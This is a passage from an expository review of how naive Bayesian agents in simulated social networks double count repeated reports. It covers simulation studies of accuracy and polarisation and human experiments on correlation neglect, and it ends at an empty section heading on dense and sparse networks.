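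In typical runs, the communicating agents converge on the truth faster than their shadows do, and their average credence is closer to the ideal agent's. That average usually remains less extreme than the ideal agent's credence until they all converge, because each communicating agent has received only part of the evidence. Occasionally the communicating agents become clearly more confident than all the evidence in the network warrants. Hahn presents these runs as illustrations and doesn't say how often this happens, but she expects it to be more likely when agents communicate a lot relative to how much they inquire.

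Double counting can bring an agent closer to the ideal agent at first. Suppose ten agents each get one result from inquiry that is 67% accurate, and seven results favour p. The ideal agent has four more results for p than against it, which gives odds of 16 to 1 and a credence of 94%. Without communication, the ten agents' average credence would be 57%. Now suppose one agent has learned of three results for p and one against. She should be 80% sure, but if she counts each result twice, she reaches the ideal agent's 94%. Counting them a third time takes her to 98%, which is too high. At 94% she has made two errors that happen to cancel out, so an agent can be close to the ideal agent without having weighed her evidence correctly.

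To show how fast the repetition grows, Hahn also simulated ten agents in a small-world network who pass parcels of information to one another. Each agent starts with one parcel and in every round passes on copies of everything she holds, as with the signals in Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan's model. Ideally everyone would end up with ten parcels, one from each agent. The numbers are easiest to work out for a simpler network, a ring of ten agents with two neighbours each.

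| Round | Parcels each agent holds | Agents they came from | Copies of her own parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 243 | 10 | 51 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 10 | 8,955 |

After two rounds, a third of the information an agent holds is her own, and she has heard nothing from half the group. In the ring, these imbalances eventually fade because everyone has the same number of neighbours. In Hahn's small-world network, agents in different positions still held different mixtures of parcels of information after ten rounds. Adding a single link between two agents on opposite sides of the ring is enough to make the imbalances permanent. The parcel from each of these two agents eventually makes up 15% of everyone's store, twice the share of a parcel from one of the agents furthest from the new link.

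Real people sometimes recognise information they have heard before. Hahn points out that a listener who hears "John said he saw a bear" from several people can tell that they are all repeating one sighting. The listener can't tell this if they say only that someone saw a bear. She therefore expects more realistic communication to reduce the repetition but not remove it.

### Groups that share their data

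Dense networks can be less accurate even if nobody double counts. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this in 2007 and 2010 with models based on work by the economists Bala and Goyal. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the 2007 model using the example of a group of doctors. An old drug works half the time and a new drug works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that the new drug's success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%.

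1. Each doctor starts with a random credence that the new drug is better.
2. In every round she gives 1,000 patients whichever drug she thinks better.
3. She sees her own results and those of her contacts, and updates on all of them by Bayes' rule.
4. The simulation ends when everyone uses the old drug or is almost certain that the new one is better.

The doctors share only their own data. Different patients' results are conditionally independent, so multiplying their likelihood ratios is correct. But the doctors learn nothing about the new drug from patients who take the old one. Suppose a doctor is 52% sure that the new drug is better, and 480 of 1,000 patients recover with it. The likelihood ratio is 0.85, so her credence falls to 48% and she goes back to the old drug. In a dense network, the same unlucky results reach many doctors at once, and if they all give up the new drug, nobody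 collects the evidence that could correct the mistake. In a sparse network, some doctors are more likely to keep testing it.

Zollman found that sparse networks were slower to reach agreement but more often right. Rosenstock and colleagues tested how robust this finding is, with at least 10,000 runs for each combination of settings. They compared a complete network, where everyone is linked to everyone else, with a ring. With ten doctors each treating 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points if the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5% and above. The advantage was also smaller in larger groups. With 100 doctors and a success rate of 50.1%, the complete network found the better drug in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network.

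The advantage of sparse networks grew when doctors treated fewer patients per round, because small batches are more often misleading. Rosenstock and colleagues never found dense networks more accurate in this model. They conclude that sparse networks help only when the problem is hard, and that other remedies don't require people to ignore good data. Scientists could instead be more stubborn, keep exploring options that look worse, or insist on more data before accepting a theory. In a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, complete networks did better than rings once agents explored enough.

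Distrusting other people's evidence is a disadvantage when that evidence is new. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) reports simulations in the same tradition, in which agents who discounted their neighbours' data took longer to reach the truth. The network's shape also affected how much ignorance persisted, even when overall connectivity was the same. Shape mattered in the Laputa simulations too, although the agents in the 2023 simulations shared data.

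### The same evidence communicated in different ways

Zollman's doctors differ from Laputa's agents in how they investigate as well as how they communicate. Assaad, in *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, removes the first difference by running several kinds of communication on the same evidence. Groups of ten agents investigate a true hypothesis for 100 rounds. Each agent has between two and eight neighbours and runs one test per round. In different simulations, the tests are between 51% and 90% accurate. Every agent has four separate credences, one for each version of the group:

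- Without communication, she uses only her own test results.
- With data sharing, each neighbour passes on the latest test result, and she adds it to her own evidence.
- With averaging, her credence is halfway between the one her own results support and her neighbours' average credence.
- With testimony, each neighbour says whether the hypothesis is more likely true or false, and she gives each report the weight of one test result.

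Assaad scored the agents by their squared error. In half of the design the agents interpreted results correctly, and in the other half each agent had a random bias that made her overvalue or undervalue evidence for the hypothesis.

| Rank by accuracy | Unbiased agents | Biased agents with weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data sharing | Averaging |
| 2 | Averaging | No communication |
| 3 | No communication | Data sharing |
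| 4 | Testimony | Testimony |

Sharing data can make biased agents less accurate because their bias applies to each additional result. If the tests are 55% accurate, about 40% of the agents have a bias strong enough to outweigh the evidence on average, so they become more confident in the falsehood as they see more results. Averaging helps because biases in opposite directions partly cancel.

Testimony often led unbiased groups to agree on the falsehood, and no other method did. Suppose an agent has four neighbours who all think the hypothesis is false. In each round she hears four reports against it and counts each as much as a test. Even if her own test supports the hypothesis every time, the reports outweigh it by four to one. She soon agrees with her neighbours and tells them so. Groups also became almost certain even when the tests were barely better than chance, so the accuracy of their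 final opinion depended heavily on the first few rounds.

Assaad concludes that "yes" and "no" reports are too crude for scientific communication and that scientists should share more of their evidence or opinions. Crude messages certainly lose information, but this can't be the whole explanation. In the first round, each agent's opinion rests on a single test, so her neighbours learn exactly what they would have learned from her data, and they give her report the correct weight. In later rounds she mostly restates what she already thought, including what she learned from them, but they count her report as another test.

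### Where the harm comes from

Agents who shared testimony did worse than agents who shared data because testimony loses information, but this doesn't explain why they also did worse than agents who shared nothing. An unbiased agent who knew exactly how her neighbours arrived at their reports could give those reports no weight, so on average her squared error would be no larger with them than without them. If communication doesn't affect how agents investigate, it can make an unbiased agent's credence less accurate on average only when she weighs the reports wrongly. Assaad's unbiased agents weigh each neighbour's first report correctly, so their poor results come from treating later reports as independent of what they have already heard.

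Angere and Olsson's agents also make other errors. Their initial trust in their own inquiry averages about 75%, even when inquiry is only 55% accurate, and they can come to believe that good inquiry is systematically wrong. The New Inquiry rule stops most repetition without changing how the agents weigh reports. Under that rule, V-value no longer fell as links increased, so repetition probably caused much of the decline in the accuracy of individual credences.

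This is consistent with Assaad's results, in which agents using testimony do badly despite getting new evidence every round, because New Inquiry is a stricter rule. Under it, an agent who thinks the hypothesis is false can't repeat that opinion after a result that supports the hypothesis, whereas Assaad's agents report their overall opinion whatever the latest test showed.

Majorities can lose accuracy even when nobody assumes that reports are independent. In the earlier example, rational people see only each other's choices and copy the first few, and 81% of long lines settle on the better option. If just eleven of these people chose separately, their majority would be right 97% of the time. Some of the loss among Hahn and colleagues' voters could therefore have occurred even if they had weighed every report correctly. Rational voters who shared all their data would avoid this loss, because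 each could count the evidence herself.

Double counting doesn't always make dense networks worse. As Zollman points out in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, the complete network is among the best for equally reliable agents who repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions. If everyone gives all opinions equal weight, the group reaches the correct average after one round, and further averaging changes nothing.

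The rule people use to learn from each other can also reverse the effect of a network's structure. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) found that well-connected networks did better than poorly connected ones when people copied the most common solution among their contacts, but worse when people copied the contact with the highest payoff.

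A simulation measuring the effect of the independence assumption alone would have to keep the network and evidence the same and change only how agents interpret what they hear. Eyster and Rabin's comparison of naive and rational lines of speakers comes close to this. Confident errors were so rare in the rational lines that the assumption accounts for nearly all of those in the naive lines. Repeating the comparison in Laputa would require agents who allow for every route by which a piece of evidence could have reached them, which Hahn considers computationally intractable even for the small networks she simulated.

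## Extreme and divided opinion among naive Bayesian agents

If everyone in a group is undecided, the group's average squared error is 0.25. It is also 0.25 if three quarters of the members are certain of the truth and one quarter are certain of the falsehood. Most people would call only the second group polarised, so a measure of average accuracy can't show whether communication divides people.

### Three meanings of polarisation

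Hahn distinguishes three things that psychologists call polarisation. A group can shift to a more extreme view, as when moderately profeminist women in a 1975 study by Myers became more strongly profeminist after talking to each other. A group can also split into opposed camps. And people can react in opposite ways to the same evidence. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read one study suggesting that it deters crime and another suggesting that it doesn't, and both sides became more convinced of their original view.

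A shift toward a more extreme opinion can be justified. Suppose ten people are each 55% sure of something, and each relies on separate evidence. Their combined evidence supports a credence of 88%, so all ten should become more confident when they share their opinions. But if they all read the same article, they should stay at 55%. Naive agents become more confident in both cases, and if they keep talking they go past 88%.

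Double counting can also split a group whose members all trust each other equally. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carol all talk to each other, and so do David, Emma and Fred. Carol and David are the only link between the two trios. Everyone starts undecided, has a fixed trust of 2/3 in everyone else and in inquiry, and speaks when more than 60% sure.

1. Anna's inquiry supports p, and Fred's supports not-p. Each tells the other two members of the trio, so one trio is now 67% sure of p and the other 67% sure of not-p.
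2. From then on, everyone speaks to all their contacts in every round. Anna hears "p" twice per round, and her odds on p rise fourfold each time.
3. Carol hears "p" from Anna and Ben but "not p" from David, so her odds only double.
4. After ten such rounds, Carol's odds on p are 2,048 to 1 and David's are 1 to 2,048. The others are even more extreme.

The two results cancel out, so all six should be at 50%. If everyone could have talked to everyone else, they would all have heard both results at once and stayed at 50%. The split therefore depends on the network as well as on the double counting.

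Two listeners react to a single message in opposite ways only if one treats it as evidence for p and the other treats it as evidence against p. In Laputa, that requires one listener's mean trust in the source to be above 1/2 and the other's to be below. If they have the same trust in the source, its message multiplies their odds by the same number, and counting it again only moves them further in the same direction. LMU Munich's *polarization and disagreement* describes a result by Henderson and Gebharter that differences in trust can move listeners apart even if they start with the same credence.

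Outside Laputa, other background beliefs can have the same effect. Olsson quotes an example from Jern, Chang and Kemp in which high cholesterol suggests one disease if a patient's blood sugar is low and another if it is high. Two doctors who disagree about the patient's blood sugar can draw opposite conclusions from the same cholesterol test.

### Debates in which nobody inquires

In his 2013 paper, Olsson used Laputa to simulate debates in a closed room. All the agents could talk to each other, but none gathered evidence from outside. They mostly trusted each other, started with credences in p just above 0.5 on average, and typically spoke only when about 75% sure. He ran 1,000 networks for ten steps each, and nearly every agent ended up almost certain of p.

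The agents in these networks received no outside evidence during the debate. If their messages are statements of opinion, the agents could justifiably become more confident only by learning about the evidence for each other's starting credences. Any further increase in confidence would come from repetition. Olsson prefers to interpret each message as a new argument, in which case the shift may be justified.

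He then changed whether agents trusted each other and whether they were honest.

| | Agents trust each other | Agents distrust each other |
|---|---|---|
| Agents say what they believe | Shift to a more extreme view | Split into two camps |
| Agents say what they don't believe | Split into two camps | Shift to a more extreme view |

Groups split when trust didn't match honesty. Olsson based this finding partly on networks he watched on screen, because the program's summary pooled the final credences from all networks and didn't show how each one had divided.

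The beliefs of two honest agents who distrust each other can diverge even if both start out believing p. Suppose Anna is 75% sure of p and Ben is 65% sure. Each has a fixed trust of 0.38 in the other and speaks when at least 58% sure.

| Round | What they say | Anna's credence in p | Ben's credence in p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 75% | 65% |
| 1 | Both say "p" | 65% | 53% |
| 2 | Anna says "p", Ben is silent | 65% | 41% |
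| 3 | Anna says "p", Ben says "not p" | 75% | 30% |
| 4 | Anna says "p", Ben says "not p" | 83% | 21% |

Each treats the other's message as evidence for the opposite, so once Ben has changed sides, their exchanges make Anna surer of p and Ben surer of not-p. In Olsson's own version, the agents also revise how much they trust each other, and disagreement deepens their distrust. Distrust starts the split, but the agents become certain only because they treat every repetition as new evidence.

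### Fifty agents under many conditions

*Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents* tests whether groups also split when their members inquire. Each group had 50 agents, who inquired and talked for 30 steps. Their inquiry was right about 60% of the time, and they could repeat themselves freely. Pallavicini and colleagues compared five kinds of group: one undecided, two already divided to different degrees, and two leaning towards the truth to different degrees.

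They also varied how much agents trusted their own inquiry and each other. In one arrangement the two kinds of trust rose together, and in the others one kind stayed slightly above 0.5 on average while the other kind varied. They tested 285 combinations in all, with 19 levels of trust in each arrangement. They measured polarisation by the standard deviation of the agents' credences, which is 0 if everyone agrees and 0.5 if half are certain of p and half are certain of not-p.

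Every kind of group polarised, most of them to the maximum. According to Olsson's summary, the undecided groups split into two equal-sized camps, one certain of p and the other certain of not-p. Groups that leaned towards the truth also split, but the camp that believed the truth was larger.

With trust revision turned off, groups still split, but more slowly. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result, because Pallavicini and colleagues had to collect it by hand from individual runs. Turning off revision also leaves the agents' initial distrust in place. If trust levels have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.2, as in some of these groups, about 40% are below 0.5. The test therefore shows that groups can split without changes in trust, but it doesn't show that they can split if all trust levels are equal.

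Pallavicini and colleagues concluded that double counting did not cause the polarisation, because the groups polarised even under the New Inquiry rule. But that rule still lets agents report opinions that rest mainly on what others told them. Pallavicini and colleagues also ruled out dense networks and the fact that a Bayesian can never change her mind after reaching a credence of 0 or 1, which keeps existing camps in place but doesn't create them.

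### Echo chambers in large networks

In *Large networks of rational agents form persistent echo chambers*, Madsen, Bailey and Pilditch (2018) simulated up to 1,000 agents estimating a quantity whose true value is 0.5. Each agent starts with the average of five noisy samples and a measure of how uncertain that average is. Agents report their estimates honestly and fully trust everyone they listen to, but they usually listen only to others whose estimates are close enough to their own. The more certain an agent is, the closer the other agent's estimate has to be.

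Most agents moved towards 0.5, but some became certain of other values and stayed there. When agents could search more of the population, more of them ended up with wrong answers, because even those with extreme estimates could find others who agreed with them. Madsen and colleagues also made 20% of the agents seek out others who disagreed with them. This made linked agents' beliefs only about 2% less alike, and had no effect when agents listened only to those very close to their own view. Broadcasting the true value to everyone reduced the number of extreme agents but didn't eliminate them. Broadcasts worked better early, before agents had become certain.

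The agents treat each estimate they hear as new evidence, and the paper doesn't discuss whether the estimates depend on each other. Dependence matters because an agent's certainty determines whom she listens to. Suppose her estimate is 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and she listens to anyone within two standard deviations. She will then listen to estimates from 0.2 to 0.6, a range that includes the truth. Now suppose ten equally certain neighbours also tell her 0.4. If their estimates were independent of hers and of each other, the standard rule for normal distributions would reduce her standard deviation to 0.03, and she would listen only to estimates from 0.34 to 0.46, which excludes the truth. If they were all repeating evidence she already had, her standard deviation should stay at 0.1 and she should still listen to estimates from 0.2 to 0.6.

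Madsen and colleagues conclude that social networks are enough to create echo chambers among "error-free" agents, but their agents do make an error if they mistake repeated estimates for new evidence. The paper's formula also departs from Bayes' rule because it divides by the probability of a message under the true distribution, which the agents don't know, instead of using their own expectations. The results show that echo chambers can form without dishonesty or distrust, but not that a network would create them among agents who understood where their evidence came from.

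### Communication and trust revision compared

In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn and colleagues separated the effects of communication and trust revision. They simulated small-world networks of 30, 60 or 90 agents, keeping the number of direct neighbours constant. Every agent started undecided. At each of 50 steps, an agent had a 10% chance of getting a result from inquiry and, if she was more than 80% sure of either answer, a 25% chance of communicating. Results were 55%, 66% or 75% accurate.

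In half of the conditions, agents had a fixed trust of 0.66 in every source. In the other half, they started with about the same average trust and revised it as in Laputa. Each agent again had a shadow who never communicated. Hahn and colleagues ran each combination 100 times. They called a group polarised if at least one agent was more than 99.9% sure that the hypothesis was true and at least one was more than 99.9% sure that it was false.

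| | Without communication | With communication |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trust | No polarised groups | Some, and more in larger networks |
| Revised trust | Some polarised groups | More still, with the effect growing with network size |

Communication and trust revision each increased polarisation, and together they could increase it by more than the sum of their separate effects, especially in larger networks. Groups with less accurate evidence polarised more often. The overall pattern also held for a second measure, the largest gap between neighbouring credences in a group.

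The agents with fixed trust all give every message the same weight, so differences in trust can't explain why they split. Hahn and colleagues attribute the effect of communication to double counting. Their simulations support this explanation but don't isolate double counting as the cause, because none of the communicating agents avoided it.

The effect of network structure fits Hahn and colleagues' explanation. When they rewired the networks so that agents' neighbours were less likely to know each other, fixed-trust agents tended to polarise less. An agent who trusts everyone can hold on to an unpopular view only if enough of her neighbours keep repeating it, as in the two trios. The trend didn't appear among agents who revised their trust, since they can dismiss people who disagree.

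One reason the shadows with fixed trust never polarised is that they had too little evidence. To become 99.9% sure, a shadow needed at least eleven more results on one side than on the other, but shadows got only five results on average. Hahn and colleagues also tried settings with about 25 results per agent, and communication still increased polarisation.

Trust revision makes it easier for an isolated agent to form an extreme belief. Under Laputa's rule, seven agreeing results from her own inquiry are enough to raise her credence above 99.9%, although they justify a credence of only 89% if she doesn't know how reliable her inquiry is.

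The effect of network size is harder to interpret. Both measures count a group as strongly polarised even if 89 agents are certain of the truth and one is certain of the falsehood. Larger networks have more places where such a minority could form. If each cluster of ten agents had an independent 5% chance of settling on the falsehood, the chance that at least one cluster did so would be 14% with three clusters and 37% with nine. Hahn and colleagues point out that polarisation among fixed-trust shadows didn't rise with group size, so size alone can't be the explanation. But the shadows could hardly become extreme anyway, so they are a weak test of this.

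In a different model, by O'Connor and Weatherall, larger communities also polarise more often. The blogger jweisber explains that a large community is more likely to include strong sceptics from the start, and that agents in this model polarise only if they distrust those who disagree with them. Hahn and colleagues' agents all start undecided and can polarise without distrust.

Agents were more accurate, as measured by average squared error, when inquiry gave more accurate results. Network size had no systematic effect on accuracy, and trust revision again made little difference. Communicating made agents more accurate if their evidence was good and less accurate if it was poor. When agents inquired more and talked less, communication improved accuracy at every network size.

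### Whether these agents are rational

Olsson's claim that even ideally rational inquirers become extreme or divided comes with a condition, that Bayesian reasoning is the correct standard. The argument is:

1. Updating by Bayes' rule is rational.
2. The agents in these simulations update by Bayes' rule.
3. Therefore, the extreme or divided opinions they reach are rational.

The second premise is doubtful because the agents assume that their sources are independent. Olsson offers a possible defence in a footnote to his 2020 reply to Pallavicini and colleagues. He writes that in the classical Bayesian tradition, rationality requires coherent beliefs but no particular initial beliefs. He is referring to beliefs about reliability, but one could say the same of the belief that one's neighbours never talk to each other.

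Neither this defence nor the appeal to a default assumption of independence covers an agent who hears her own message come back to her, because Bayes' rule requires her to use everything she knows.

Laputa also departs from Bayes' rule in a simpler case, with one source and no conversation. Olsson's reply describes John, who is 25% sure of p, and Mary, who is 75% sure. Both listen to a source that keeps saying "p". Their trust functions are bell curves with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so each thinks the source is equally likely to be better or worse than chance. The first message doesn't change either credence in p, but it raises Mary's mean trust to 0.51 and lowers John's to 0.49. From the second message on, their credences move apart.

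Under Bayes' rule, neither credence should ever change. Because the trust functions are symmetrical, a source that is right 60% of the time is as probable as one that is right 40% of the time. The first is as likely to say "p" ten times in a row when p is true as the second is when p is false. The same holds for every other pair of accuracy rates that add up to 100%, so ten messages of "p" are not evidence for or against p, even if the source makes a new inquiry before each one.

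Mary mistakenly counts her initial opinion twice. She trusts the source more because it agrees with her, and then she becomes surer of her opinion because a source she trusts agrees with it. This happens because Laputa stores her credence and her trust separately. The second premise is therefore false for these agents, whether or not it is reasonable to assume that different people are independent.

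In another version, Mary's mean trust is 0.54 and John's is 0.46. One message then moves Mary from 75% to 78% and John from 25% to 22%, as Bayes' rule requires. Two people can therefore react rationally to the same message in opposite ways. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* argues that even an infinite stream of shared evidence doesn't guarantee that ideally rational agents will avoid polarisation. But in Olsson's simulation, Mary and John become almost certain of opposite answers after 20 steps, when they should still be at 78% and 22% if the source is only repeating itself.

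### Predictable changes of mind

In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst argues that standard Bayesian models can't fully explain polarisation as rational, because real people's opinions often change in predictable directions. On the standard theory, a person's credence today must equal the average of the credences she might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is (the martingale property). If she is 55% sure of something but expects a discussion to leave her 99% sure, she should be 99% sure already. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst defends predictable polarisation as rational by rejecting some of the standard assumptions.

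Naive agents don't foresee their own shifts in belief. An agent in Olsson's closed room thinks the next message could move her either way, because she doesn't realise that her neighbours will repeat what they have heard. Someone who understood the network could predict that the whole group would become almost certain. If the agent learned this and kept updating naively, she would violate the martingale property, which her updating satisfies only under her mistaken model of her neighbours.

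### Can a divided group have gained?

Olsson also defends polarisation by showing that a group can become more successful as it divides. He measures success by the members' average credence in the truth. Suppose p is true, and Mary starts with a credence of 75% in p and John with 10%. If Mary becomes certain of p and John becomes certain of not-p, their average credence in p rises from 42.5% to 50%. In a typical batch of simulations, the average credence in the truth rose by 0.119 while the standard deviation rose by 0.257.

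Whether John and Mary gain depends on how one measures success. Their average squared error rises from 0.44 to 0.5, because John's move from 10% to 0% increases his squared error by more than Mary's falls. The size of the gain in average credence also does not show whether either of them responded correctly to the evidence. Olsson acknowledges that if Mary had started at 90% and John at 25%, the same process would have lowered their average credence from 57.5% to 50%.

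### Evidence about one's own judgment

Pallavicini and colleagues think the agents lack higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone has judged the evidence on the original question. For example, if an equally careful colleague disagrees with you, this may be a reason to doubt your own judgment as well as hers. In Laputa, disagreement can lower an agent's trust in her neighbour, but not her trust in her own inquiry. Pallavicini and colleagues suggest that this is why agents become so confident and divided, but they don't specify or test a new updating rule.

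In *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, Olsson replies that lowering agents' trust in their own inquiry can't prevent polarisation in a closed room, where nobody inquires. He thinks it would probably make little difference elsewhere either, because most of the information in the simulations comes from communication. This is a good objection to the remedy, which might even make matters worse, since an agent who trusts her own inquiry less will depend more on what others repeat. But higher-order evidence could instead directly limit how sure agents become of p, and Olsson's reply doesn't rule that out.

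Such a correction would still have to account for dependence. Pallavicini and colleagues note that an agent has a strong reason to think she is wrong if several independent sources disagree with her. Ten people who copied one person give her much less reason to think so. An agent who counted them as ten separate critics would doubt herself too much, for the same reason that naive agents usually become too confident.

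Olsson's own explanation is that agents judge sources by whether they say what the agents expect, and allow that a source may be systematically wrong. This explains opposite reactions to the same message, but not the results for Hahn and colleagues' fixed-trust agents, who never revise their trust and never think a source is worse than chance.

### Division without double counting

Agents can also divide when none of them counts evidence twice. In *Rational Polarization*, Assaad and Hahn (2024) simulated 50 agents who exchanged ten labelled pieces of evidence. The agents remembered everything, recognised repeats and interpreted the evidence in the same way. When they passed on pieces at random or favoured recent ones, every connected group eventually agreed on the credence that all ten pieces together supported.

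Groups stayed divided if agents passed on only what they considered the strongest evidence for their current view. Once an agent had shared that evidence with her neighbours, she had nothing more to say unless she heard stronger evidence for her view or changed her mind. Some evidence therefore never reached parts of the network. Division was greatest when each agent had two neighbours and the evidence was evenly balanced; credences then typically spanned a range of 0.9. Division almost vanished in dense networks with conclusive evidence.

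Assaad and Hahn's agents ended with a wide variety of intermediate credences, whereas agents in Laputa tend to end up certain. People can thus disagree because some evidence doesn't reach everyone, but double counting helps explain why they become so sure. Assaad and Hahn consider their agents more rational than Laputa's, though they accept that this depends on whether it is rational to share only one's best evidence, which they defend as a sensible way to save time.

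### Dependence that nobody can remove

In the debate about rationality, Hahn accepts that Laputa's agents are "not optimally Bayesian", but argues that nobody could do much better in a large network. She reasons that people don't know who has talked to whom, and that they usually hear opinions that already combine many pieces of evidence.

On this view, all three kinds of polarisation are unsurprising. Group members who lean towards a view usually have more or stronger evidence for it, so sharing that evidence pushes them further in the same direction, and hearing it repeated pushes them further than the evidence supports. Groups split because people in different parts of the network hear different pieces of evidence repeated. If four of ten original pieces support a claim and six oppose it, someone who mostly hears copies of the four may believe it while someone elsewhere rejects it. People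 also react differently to the same message because their earlier beliefs affect how much they trust its source.

Hahn's argument is a good reason not to infer bias or motivated reasoning merely from a group's extreme or divided opinions. It is a weaker defence of the agents' credences, because an agent who can't trace her neighbours' evidence may not be to blame for counting it several times, but her ignorance doesn't make the evidence any stronger.

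## Whether people treat dependent reports as independent

The theorems and simulations describe groups of naive Bayesian agents. They apply to human groups only if people also treat dependent reports as independent. Economists and psychologists have tested whether people do this in experiments where they control how the reports depend on each other, so they can compare people's answers with both the correct answer and the naive one.

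### Estimates from overlapping reports

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid participants to accurately estimate hidden numbers, described as the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate that was right on average but not exact. Every participant saw A's estimate directly and learned about the others from three intermediaries. In the uncorrelated condition, each intermediary passed on the estimate of B, C or D unchanged. In the correlated condition, each intermediary averaged the estimate of B, C or D with A's and reported the result.

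In one round the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. Participants in the uncorrelated condition saw these numbers and could average them to get 7.75. Participants in the correlated condition saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They knew how the intermediaries worked, so they could recover the original estimates. For instance, if 12 and another number average 10.5, the other number must be 9. Averaging the recovered estimates also gives 7.75. Someone who averages the four reports as they stand gets 9.88. This gives computer A's estimate 62.5% of the weight instead of the 25% it should have, because it appears once on its own and makes up half of each of the other three reports.

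The true number in this round was 10, so the naive answer was closer, but only by luck, since computer A's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. Over many rounds, a plain average of the overlapping reports is about as accurate as an average of 2.3 independent estimates, even though the reports draw on four.

Enke and Zimmermann measured each answer with a naivety parameter, χ:

χ = (answer − correct answer) / (fully naive answer − correct answer)

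χ is 0 for someone who corrects completely for the overlap and 1 for someone who ignores it. The median answer in the correlated condition of this round was 9.2, which gives a χ of 0.68. Enke and Zimmermann measured each participant's general tendency by her median χ over ten rounds. The table shows the median participant's χ in several versions of the experiment, each with 46 or 47 people.

| Version of the task | Median χ |
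|---|---|
| Uncorrelated reports | 0.05 |
| Correlated reports | 0.68 |
| Correlated reports, with stakes three times as high | 0.65 |
| Correlated reports in a simpler task | 0.00 |
| Correlated reports, with a hint to think about what the intermediaries do | 0.09 |
| Correlated reports, with advice to work out the average of the computers' estimates | 0.00 |

Participants differed a good deal. Enke and Zimmermann fitted a statistical model with two types of people to the correlated conditions and estimated that 17% of participants belonged to a group with an average χ of 0.06 and 83% to a group with an average of 0.79. Most participants were therefore not fully naive, but their answers were much closer to the naive answer than to the correct one.

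### Not noticing the problem

Tripling the stakes made almost no difference, though it should have helped if participants had seen the overlap but not thought it worth the effort to correct for. In their 2013 working paper, Enke and Zimmermann suggested that people were unable to understand the correlation, based on this result and a link between the error and cognitive ability.

The later versions of the task suggest instead that the main difficulty was noticing that the reports overlapped in a way that mattered. Participants could do the arithmetic when the instructions told them what to work out. They also did well when the instructions only told them to think carefully about what the intermediaries did, without saying how to use this. This difficulty would also explain why more money didn't help, since participants who saw no problem had no reason to try harder. In the simpler task, the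 median participant noticed the problem without any hint, though individual answers still varied widely.

Participants corrected a distortion that they could find in a single report but missed one that depended on how several reports were related. When the intermediaries multiplied the computers' estimates by 1.5, the median participant corrected for this completely. In another version, three machines added a known number to each of the overlapping reports. Participants generally subtracted that number but then treated the corrected reports as if they were independent.

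Experience didn't stop people from treating correlated reports as independent. Enke and Zimmermann had groups of four buyers and four sellers trade an asset whose value was a hidden number they could estimate from reports, and told them the true value after each round. In one round, the correct estimate was about 38,900, while treating the reports as fully independent gave about 25,600. The median price was 41,000 in markets with uncorrelated reports and 35,000 in markets with correlated ones. The gap did not shrink over the ten rounds, and the more traders neglected the correlation, the less they earned.

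Imaginary containers and intermediaries are artificial, so Enke and Zimmermann also used real newspaper articles about German economic growth in 2012. One article reported a joint forecast of 0.9% by several research institutes. Another reported an earlier forecast of 1.3% by one of those institutes, whose view the joint forecast already included. People who read only the first article gave a median estimate of 0.82%. Those who read both gave 1.10%, exactly halfway between the two forecasts. The result was almost the same when people also needed the second article to answer a separate question about jobs. This suggests that they did not use its forecast only because they assumed the experimenters would not show them a useless article.

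### Learning from other people's judgments

In experiments by Fränken and colleagues, participants imagined that they had crash-landed on one of two planets. On Planet Blue two thirds of the fish are blue, and on Planet Red two thirds are red. Over ten turns, each player occasionally caught a fish and repeatedly rated how confident they were about which planet they were on, from "highly confident" of blue to "highly confident" of red. The main player, A, could see the ratings that B and C had given on earlier turns but not the fish they had caught.

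Fränken and colleagues compared each person's ratings with three models. One ignored the other players, and the other two were their naive and rational models. Only the rational model accounts for who can see whose ratings. Each model also had a version in which people tended to repeat their own last rating, and these versions fit the ratings best.

In the first experiment, 146 people played with two simulated partners, B and C, whose ratings pointed in opposite directions. Every participant saw the same ratings, but some learned that C could see B's ratings. In that case, C must have caught enough fish to outweigh B's opinion, which made Planet Red more likely overall. Only 34% of these participants favoured Planet Red at the end. Across all versions of this experiment, the naive model best described 48% of people and the rational model 24%.

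The second experiment used groups of three real people, all of whom knew who could see whose ratings. When C could see B's ratings, the naive model best described 62% of the people playing A and the rational model only 10%, though these figures come from just 21 groups. In the third experiment, the players had to guess who could see whose ratings. The naive model fit best for 41% and the rational model for 23% when B and C were in fact independent, but each fit best for 29% when C could see B's ratings.

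An agent who corrects for dependence can also go wrong if she misjudges how other people think. The rational model assumes that B and C are rational too. Suppose C sees B lean towards blue and leans the same way, then catches a red fish but keeps his earlier rating. A rational player in A's position would wrongly conclude that C had probably not caught a red fish, because a rational C would have changed his rating. In the third experiment, the three players had caught two red fish and one blue between them. But when C could see B, the rational model's rating slightly favoured Planet Blue, while the average rating from people playing A slightly favoured Planet Red.

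Fränken and colleagues suggest that naive learning may therefore be surprisingly robust, as well as taking little effort. The evidence for robustness is thin, however. The average lean towards Planet Red was 0.29 on a scale that runs to 3, with a standard error of 0.25, and fewer than half of the people playing A favoured red at the end. The result shows more clearly that, to interpret people's opinions, a listener needs to know how they respond to what they hear as well as who has spoken to whom.

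### Dense and sparse networks of people

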